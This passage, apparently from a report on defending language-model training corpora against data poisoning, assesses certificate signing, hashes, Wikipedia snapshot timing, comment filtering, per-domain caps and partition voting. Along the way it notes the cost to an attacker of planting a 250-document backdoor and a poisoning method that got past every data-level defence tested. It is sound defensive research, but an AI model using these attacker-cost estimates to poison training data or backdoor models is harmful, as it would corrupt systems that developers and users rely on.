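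Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued, including those of customers who had used the service honestly. In an email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, the company told customers that the credentials on their pictures "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

Revoking a certificate helps only if the people checking a signature also check for revocation. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the available checking tools could detect a revoked certificate but did not do so by default. Horshack's pictures failed when that check was switched on, but heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted them. Existing users could also keep signing new pictures as long as they didn't connect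 the camera to Nikon's online service.

Signed text would have the same weakness. If a newspaper signed its articles as "human-written", a builder would know that the label came from the newspaper and that nobody had altered the article, but not whether the reporter had used a chatbot.

Signatures would help more with comments. If a cycling club signed only its own route guides, a builder could keep the guides and drop whatever visitors had added. Signatures could also make audits more effective if certificate vendors checked who their customers were, because a dishonest signer would then have more trouble replacing a certificate than a $12 domain.

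The builder would have to check signatures before extracting text, because extraction changes the file, and check again for revoked certificates just before training. The larger problem is that requiring signatures would exclude almost all of today's web text from the corpus.

### Changes to the pipeline

Carlini and colleagues proposed defences against the attacks they had studied, which used expired domains and well-timed Wikipedia edits. Graf and colleagues proposed defences against hostile comments. Only the first measure in this table is in use as a defence against poisoning, and nobody has tried the others in the work that proposed them:

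| Measure | What it should stop | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes for listed files | Someone replacing the files on an expired domain | Six datasets publish hashes | Also rejects harmless changes |
| Random snapshot order | Edits timed to just precede a Wikipedia snapshot | Estimate from past edits | Fails if the attacker keeps re-editing |
| Delay before releasing a snapshot | The same edits | Estimate from past edits | Needs trusted editors |
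| Comment-aware extraction | Hostile comments | None yet | Can remove useful discussion |
| Provenance weighting | Hostile text on pages open to anyone | None yet | Penalises honest sites |
| Comparison of crawls | Text that visitors added recently | None yet | Misses text already there in the first crawl |

With a looser type of hash, a corpus builder could keep pictures that a website had only resized. Carlini and colleagues advise against it, because an attacker could design a malicious picture with the same hash as the original.

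Random order would make a Wikipedia attack harder to time. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If the snapshot software copied articles in random order over 24 hours, a bad edit would usually disappear before the software reached it. The estimated share of articles protected is

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

This assumes that the attacker doesn't repeat the edit from new accounts. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. The team estimates that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither method transfers easily to Common Crawl, because most websites have no volunteers looking for vandalism.

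The most direct way to handle comments is to remove them during text extraction or filter them separately. WordPress runs on 85.2% of the pages where Graf and colleagues detected comments, so rules for that platform might cover most cases. If the extractor missed only one comment in ten, an attacker would need ten times as many posts to get the same number into the corpus. Removing comments takes little away from a recipe blog, but removing visitors' posts from a question-and-answer forum would remove its main content.

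With provenance weighting, the builder would sample pages less often if they let anyone post without an account. If the builder sampled those pages half as often, an attacker could compensate by posting twice as much. A club's website with carefully moderated comments would also lose as much weight as an abandoned blog if both allowed posting without an account.

Comparing crawls would flag pages with new comments. A builder could also compare labels, for example by reviewing any domain whose licence changed after years without an update. That might reveal an expired domain with a new owner, but the builder would also have to review many honest sites after a redesign.

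Some poisoned data gets past checks on the text. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that one kind survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, though they tested it in fine-tuning, not pretraining. They recommend combining records of where data came from, checks on the whole dataset, and audits of the trained model.

### Capping each source

A corpus builder can cap the number of documents taken from each domain, regardless of how the publisher labels them. This works well against publishers that produce documents in bulk. The Pravda network's 15 million articles are on 88 websites, so a cap of 1,000 documents per site would admit at most 88,000 of them, or less than 1%.

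A cap on documents per domain does much less against a simple backdoor. If the limit is 1,000, one site can supply all 250 documents the attacker needs. A limit of ten forces the attacker to use 25 domains, which cost $300 at $12 each, and a limit of one raises the price only to $3,000.

Tight caps also make the builder discard useful pages. Common Crawl's June 2026 archive averages about 62 pages per registered domain, but some valuable sites have millions. A limit of ten pages per domain would leave a national library with no more pages than a small blog. Builders can exempt sites they have reviewed, but they then have to watch for changes in who owns those sites.

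### Training on separate partitions and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the influence of each training example instead. Their method works as follows:

1. A hash of each example assigns it to one of k partitions.
2. The builder trains a separate classifier on each partition.
3. All k classifiers judge each new item, and the most common answer wins.

A hostile example lands in only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. The number of hostile examples that the result can withstand is therefore about

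(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

For instance, suppose 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote that a page is an advertisement and 300 vote that it isn't. The gap is 400 votes, so it would take at least 200 hostile examples to change the answer, whatever they contain and whether or not anyone recognises them.

It also doesn't mean that the answer is right. The vote may have been wrong before the attack, and each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this loss on two sets of images, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs). The last column gives the number of added or removed training images that at least half of the test images could withstand while still getting the right answer:

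| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | Not reached, as accuracy is below half |

A classifier can learn digits from 20 or 50 examples, so using many partitions helps. On the photographs, adding partitions weakened the classifiers so much that the guarantee shrank.

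If an attacker can change labels but not the images, every classifier can safely learn general features from all the images and use only its own partition's labels. With 1,000 partitions, this version classified 89.0% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the classifications of at least half the photographs could withstand 392 false labels. A corpus builder could use it when paid reviewers label pages that the builder chose. It is less suited to publishers' labels, because a publisher can also write the text.

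The vote is practical for a corpus filter because the filter is usually a small model. A builder with a million labelled pages could train 1,000 classifiers on 1,000 pages each. Assigning whole domains to partitions would make the vote harder to manipulate, since all of a domain's pages together could then change only one vote. In the advertisement example, an attacker would need about 200 domains, costing $2,400, instead of 200 pages on one site.

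The protection is still limited to a few hundred hostile examples or domains. If 5% of a million labels are false, 50,000 examples are wrong, far more than any guarantee from 1,000 classifiers can cover. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests there may be little room for improvement. If the conjecture is correct, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided the individual classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

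### Why voting does not scale to pretraining

The number of poisoned documents that the method is guaranteed to withstand can't exceed half the number of models. To withstand the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, a builder would need at least 500 separately trained language models, all giving the same answer. If only 75% of the models gave the winning answer and the rest gave the runner-up, the builder would need about 1,000.

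If the builder divides a corpus of 10 trillion tokens among 500 models, each gets 20 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in Souly and colleagues' main experiments, that is enough for a model with one billion parameters, compared with 500 billion for a model trained on the whole corpus. The builder would have the resources to train the 500 small models, but the result would be a committee of weak models. Giving each model 10 trillion tokens of its own would take 500 times as much text and, for models of the same size, about 500 times as much computing power.

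Using the models also takes a lot of computation, because every one has to run for each answer. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) measured this for fine-tuning in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. For the median test request, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 examples to change the tool chosen by vote. A response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

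In a separate test against a practical attack, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a fine-tuning dataset and divided it among 20 models. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time when the 20 models voted. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, but all 20 started from the same pretrained model. If that model already had a backdoor, all of them could inherit it, and voting would offer no guarantee against it.

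### Honouring exclusion labels and doubting inclusion labels

A builder can also drop every page that carries a valid exclusion label but require further evidence before trusting an inclusion label. The case for this policy is that wrongly keeping a page usually does more harm than wrongly dropping one.

Let p be the chance that a page is acceptable, v the value of a good page and d the damage from a bad one. Keeping the page is worthwhile on average if pv is greater than (1 − p)d, which means

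p > d / (v + d)

If a bad page does nine times as much harm as a good page does good, the builder should keep a page only when it is more than 90% likely to be acceptable. Suppose 70% of all pages are acceptable, and good pages are twice as likely as bad ones to carry an open licence. An open licence then raises the chance that a page is acceptable from 70% to 82%, which is still too low to keep it. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the chance to just over 90%. If the second sign is a copy of the first, the chance stays at 82%.

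Honouring opt-outs also gives publishers less reason to use tricks like Fuzzy Canary. The policy's weakness is that people other than the publisher can add exclusion labels, for instance by leaving a canary string in a comment. A builder could limit this by ignoring canaries in comment sections, but might then fail to filter out real test questions posted there. Overriding an opt-out is legally riskier than overriding a canary. When a platform opts out thousands of customers' sites by default, the builder can ask the platform or the site owners what they want, but it is safer to exclude the sites in the meantime.

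*GPT-NL Public Corpus* warns that obeying robots.txt alone may miss valid opt-outs, and that no readily available crawling tool finds every machine-readable form of opt-out with an acceptable error rate. GPT-NL's builders therefore used only the openly licensed part of Common Crawl, which reduces the risk of missing an opt-out but excludes most of the web.

The policy can also make a corpus less reliable when reputable sites opt out more often than others. In the sample of news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied, dropping every site that blocks an AI crawler doubled the share of misinformation sites, which had been 13%. To restore the original share, a builder would have to find and remove about 250 more misinformation sites by other means, such as independent ratings. The corpus would still lack the reporting from the 1,908 reputable sites that opted out.

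A builder should also avoid using opted-out pages as examples of bad text when training a quality classifier. If newspapers opt out more often than content farms, the classifier could learn to reject journalism, including articles from newspapers that allow training.

Builders can replace some of the missing text by paying for it. GPT-NL's public corpus has about 36 billion Dutch tokens, but its builders say it contains little recent information about the world. They added roughly 25 billion more through agreements with Dutch news publishers and other partners, so about two fifths of the model's Dutch text came from sources that had agreed to supply it.
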